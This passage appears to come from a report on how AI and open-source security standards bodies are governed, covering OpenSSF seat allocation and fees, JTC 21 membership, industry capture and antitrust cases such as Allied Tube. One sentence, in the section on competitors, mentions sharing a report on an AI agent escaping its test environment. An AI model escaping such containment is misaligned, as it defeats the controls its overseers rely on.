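A consortium can make up for such gaps by submitting its text to a qualifying body, because the circular also covers standards that such a body adopts, even if it didn't write them. SPDX 2.2.1 became an ISO/IEC standard this way, so an agency doesn't have to judge how the volunteers who wrote it ran their meetings.

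JTC 21 has the strictest voting rules of the three but is the least open. ETUC notes that all of JTC 21's current projects are confidential, and advises readers who want details of a draft to ask their national standards body. Outsiders can comment at the public enquiry, but by then the experts have usually settled the document's structure.

### What money can decide at OpenSSF

In many consortia, companies pay for seats on a governing board that raises and spends money, while a technical committee open to everyone supervises the engineering. The Linux Foundation uses this split in the Confidential Computing Consortium, which works on the kind of protected hardware that TRACE needs. The OpenSSF charter describes the arrangement in detail.

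Each premier member appoints one person to the board. General members elect one representative for every ten general members, up to three. Non-profit associate members and the technical council's chair have one seat each, and project contributors elect one more representative. Active contributors elect six of the technical council's nine members, and the board appoints the other three.

According to OpenSSF's price list, premier membership costs $270,000 a year, or $250,000 for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. General members pay between $5,000 and $50,000, depending on their size, and universities and open source foundations pay nothing.

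The members' money gives them power. The board approves the budget, decides which projects may raise their own funds, and can set up conformance programmes, which test whether products meet a specification. It can also let a project use different licence terms, and change the charter by simple majority if the Linux Foundation agrees. If two projects proposed rival signing formats, the board could not decide which had the better design, but it could pay for a test suite for one of them, which would probably matter more to customers.

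Each project governs itself, so no company can buy a vote on a project's technical details. For $5,000, the dental firm could help elect up to three board members. If its engineer contributed regularly to a project instead, the engineer could vote for six of the nine council members, and the firm would pay nothing.

The council also has some influence over money. It awarded $663,248 to 14 technical projects in 2025, up from $100,000 to five in 2024, according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The average award was about $47,000, enough for a security audit or several months of a technical writer's time. But the total is less than the price of three premier memberships, and it comes out of a budget that the board controls.

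A May 2024 version of the charter, in the Linux Foundation's *Participation Agreement*, gives the board's committees more power. If an electronic vote has not reached a majority after a week, the committee's recommendation passes by default, unless it would change the charter. Every premier member may put a representative on every committee. This version also drops the sentence that made the technical council's meetings public, although the council could still hold them in public.

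The Linux Foundation, which hosts OpenSSF, also has power. It holds the money and the trademarks, and has to approve any change to the charter. It charges 9% of OpenSSF's first $1 million of income each year and 6% of the rest. If 15 premier members each paid $250,000, the foundation's share would be $255,000.

### Who fills the seats

The annual report lists 20 board members for 2025. Three represent general members, one represents associate members and one represents individual contributors. The other 15 come from companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, IBM, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and premier members appear to have appointed them. Together they could outvote the other five by three to one, though a bank will not always want the same thing as a cloud provider.

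To prevent any one company from dominating, the charter limits companies under common ownership to two votes on the board. In 2025 both Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub had a seat, as did IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. The technical council's chair that year also worked for GitHub. A third vote for the Microsoft group would have broken the limit, so the council's engineers would have lost their board vote unless the council sent someone else.

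Elections haven't kept large firms off the technical council either. All nine of its members in 2025 worked for companies. Microsoft and GitHub employed three of them, although the charter allows a group of related companies only two voting representatives on the council. The others worked for Google, IBM, Intel, Ericsson, Bloomberg and Kusari, a small software security company. This is unsurprising because people earn a vote by contributing, and large companies can pay engineers to do so.

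OpenSSF counts more than 267 active contributors from 112 organisations, an average of between two and three each. The average is a poor measure of influence, because one company might employ 50 of them and another only one. The small core of regulars in SPDX's AI group is better evidence. That group decides by consensus, so the regulars probably shaped most of the text. They could do so because their employers gave them the time or they used their own.

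Less public information is available about JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, counted 143 members in early 2025 and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of categories. The committee's own figures would be a better source. ETUC reported that JTC 21 surveyed its members in spring 2025 about their origins, skills and the interests they represented, but published the results only internally, with a summary to follow.

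These experts don't vote on the final text, because each country has a single position. When JTC 21 considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 directly, 21 members approved, none disapproved and five abstained. But a country's position usually depends on the experts who attend its national committee, and the same company can send people to several national committees.

### Is this capture?

Critics of consortia say large firms write standards to suit themselves. The firms can answer that they employ most of the people who know how to sign or attack a model, and that formal committees have the same problem.

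Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, describes the quotas at ASTM International, which publishes technical standards for many industries. Producers may not outnumber users, consumers and people with a general interest on its voting committees. But the quotas did not apply to drafting. Robert Hamilton, a law professor who observed ASTM in the 1970s, found that small working groups did much of the detailed drafting and that most of their members came from industry.

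The IETF has no quotas or membership fees and doesn't formally require balance. It argues that letting anyone take part produces enough balance in practice. Contreras, who has been its lawyer, agrees, citing the wide respect for its standards. However, the right to take part is of limited use to people whose employers won't pay for their time. The IETF's parent organisation recognises this and pays for some people from developing countries to participate.

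Industry dominance can do harm even though formal bodies have it too, and how much harm it does depends on the subject. Google, NVIDIA and the dental firm all want a signature format that works everywhere, so it matters little that Google's engineers wrote part of it. Their interests diverge over the criteria for judging whether a model is secure. Balance therefore matters more at the Appia Foundation, where model providers help to write such criteria, than in OpenSSF's work on signing.

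Under a free licence, a volunteer who loses an argument at CoSAI can publish a different version of the paper, with credit to the original. Experts at JTC 21 don't have this protection, because they can't copy the draft and many firms will follow the official text for its legal effect. But a rival version is of little use if the document is a file format. Formal voting, which stopped a draft of prEN 18286, is a better protection in that case.

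### Why competitors may write standards together

Competitors who agree on how a product should work risk breaking antitrust law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves, but they usually judge standards by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits, such as products that work together, against any harm to competition.

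Contreras recounts the best-known abuse. In 1980 the US National Fire Protection Association was about to vote on allowing plastic tubing for electrical wires in buildings. Manufacturers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The largest manufacturer, Allied Tube, recruited 155 of them, including a sales director's wife. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on fees and travel, and its leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The plastic manufacturer sued and won a jury verdict, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1988. The Court warned companies against packing a standards body with people who share their interest in restraining competition.

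A 2004 law gives standards organisations some antitrust protection. Courts must judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can't claim triple damages from them. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part. To qualify, the organisation must have the circular's five attributes, so balance matters even to consortia that never expect to sell to the government.

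This came up in court after NSS Labs, which tested cybersecurity products, sued a standards group called AMTSO and several of its members in 2018. NSS alleged that security companies had agreed on a testing standard that disadvantaged some testers, and then refused to deal with testers who didn't follow it. The Justice Department told the court that AMTSO might not qualify for the protection because, by NSS's account, most of its members sold security products and only a few tested them. Appia has a similar mix of companies that make AI systems and companies that assess them, so it has a legal as well as a practical reason to recruit more assessors and customers.

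An industry majority is not illegal in itself. Contreras argues that deliberately packing a vote can break the law, but if one group merely dominates, the organisation may only lose its special protection. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors generally accept a standard if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and access is available on FRAND terms.

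Consortia turn these principles into rules. At the AI Alliance, a consortium that promotes open AI development, leaders of formal meetings are supposed to read out or display a reminder of competition law. Participants may not exchange confidential information, and they don't have to use any particular technology. OpenSSF's charter forbids the board from excluding a company merely because it competes with existing members. Under these principles, CoSAI's sponsors could safely agree on a format for agents' credentials, but they would take a serious risk if they also agreed to stop buying from any supplier that used a different one.

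SAFE will need similar care. A report on why an agent escaped from its test environment helps other members protect their own test environments, but its logs might contain a customer's name or the price of a contract. SAFE's staff would have to remove such details before members who compete for that customer saw the report.

### More groups, and attempts to align them

New groups are forming so quickly that their rules are hard to compare. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counted at least five major initiatives to secure open source software within about two months: Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Athena from Chainguard, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, OSERA from the financial sector, and the Open Secure AI Alliance. The US government added its own programme, Gold Eagle, in July.

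The five initiatives were responding to a real problem. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, told Poireault that the security reports and enquiries it received each month had risen from about nine to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Unless the initiatives coordinate, they could add to the duplication by each sending maintainers a fix for the same flaw.

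The AI Trust and Security Consortium followed on 11 August 2026, a week after the SAFE draft and two weeks before TRACE moved to the Linux Foundation. Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026) describes it as an independent, peer-governed initiative for AI in business. Trust3 AI is a vendor, but that doesn't disqualify the consortium, since NVIDIA started the Open Secure AI Alliance and OPAQUE started TRACE. A customer can't judge the consortium's independence from a press release, and would do better to ask whether Trust3 AI's competitors can join and vote, whether the other members can outvote the company, and who owns the consortium's name and controls its money.

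In a model that the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole published in 2006, the owner of a technology wants a standards forum that is friendly to it but also credible to users. If the technology is very attractive, the owner can choose a friendly forum and concede little. If not, it has to accept a stricter forum or offer concessions, such as lower royalties. The model fits OPAQUE well, because it is a small company that needs chipmakers and customers to accept its format, so it gains more from giving TRACE to a neutral host than from keeping control of it. NVIDIA, by contrast, could launch its alliance without a charter and still attract more than 100 members.

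Several groups are trying to align their work, mostly by comparing documents. In February 2025, OpenSSF published a baseline of security practices for open source projects, with three maturity levels. It shows how each practice relates to NIST's framework for secure software development, ISO/IEC 27001 and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. The Cloud Security Alliance has done the same for its AI controls. Such comparisons let a firm reuse evidence, but someone has to revise them whenever either document changes.

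Sharing drafts before publication could prevent more of the duplication. OpenSSF now has a representative in ETSI and contributes to several of its standards. Through ETSI's cooperation with CEN and CENELEC, it can also follow some European work that was previously closed to most community groups. MOSAIC could also reduce duplication among the consortia if its members agreed which of them would write about a subject and the others cited that text. So far it has given them a place to coordinate, but each still publishes its own documents and has no obvious reason to stop first.
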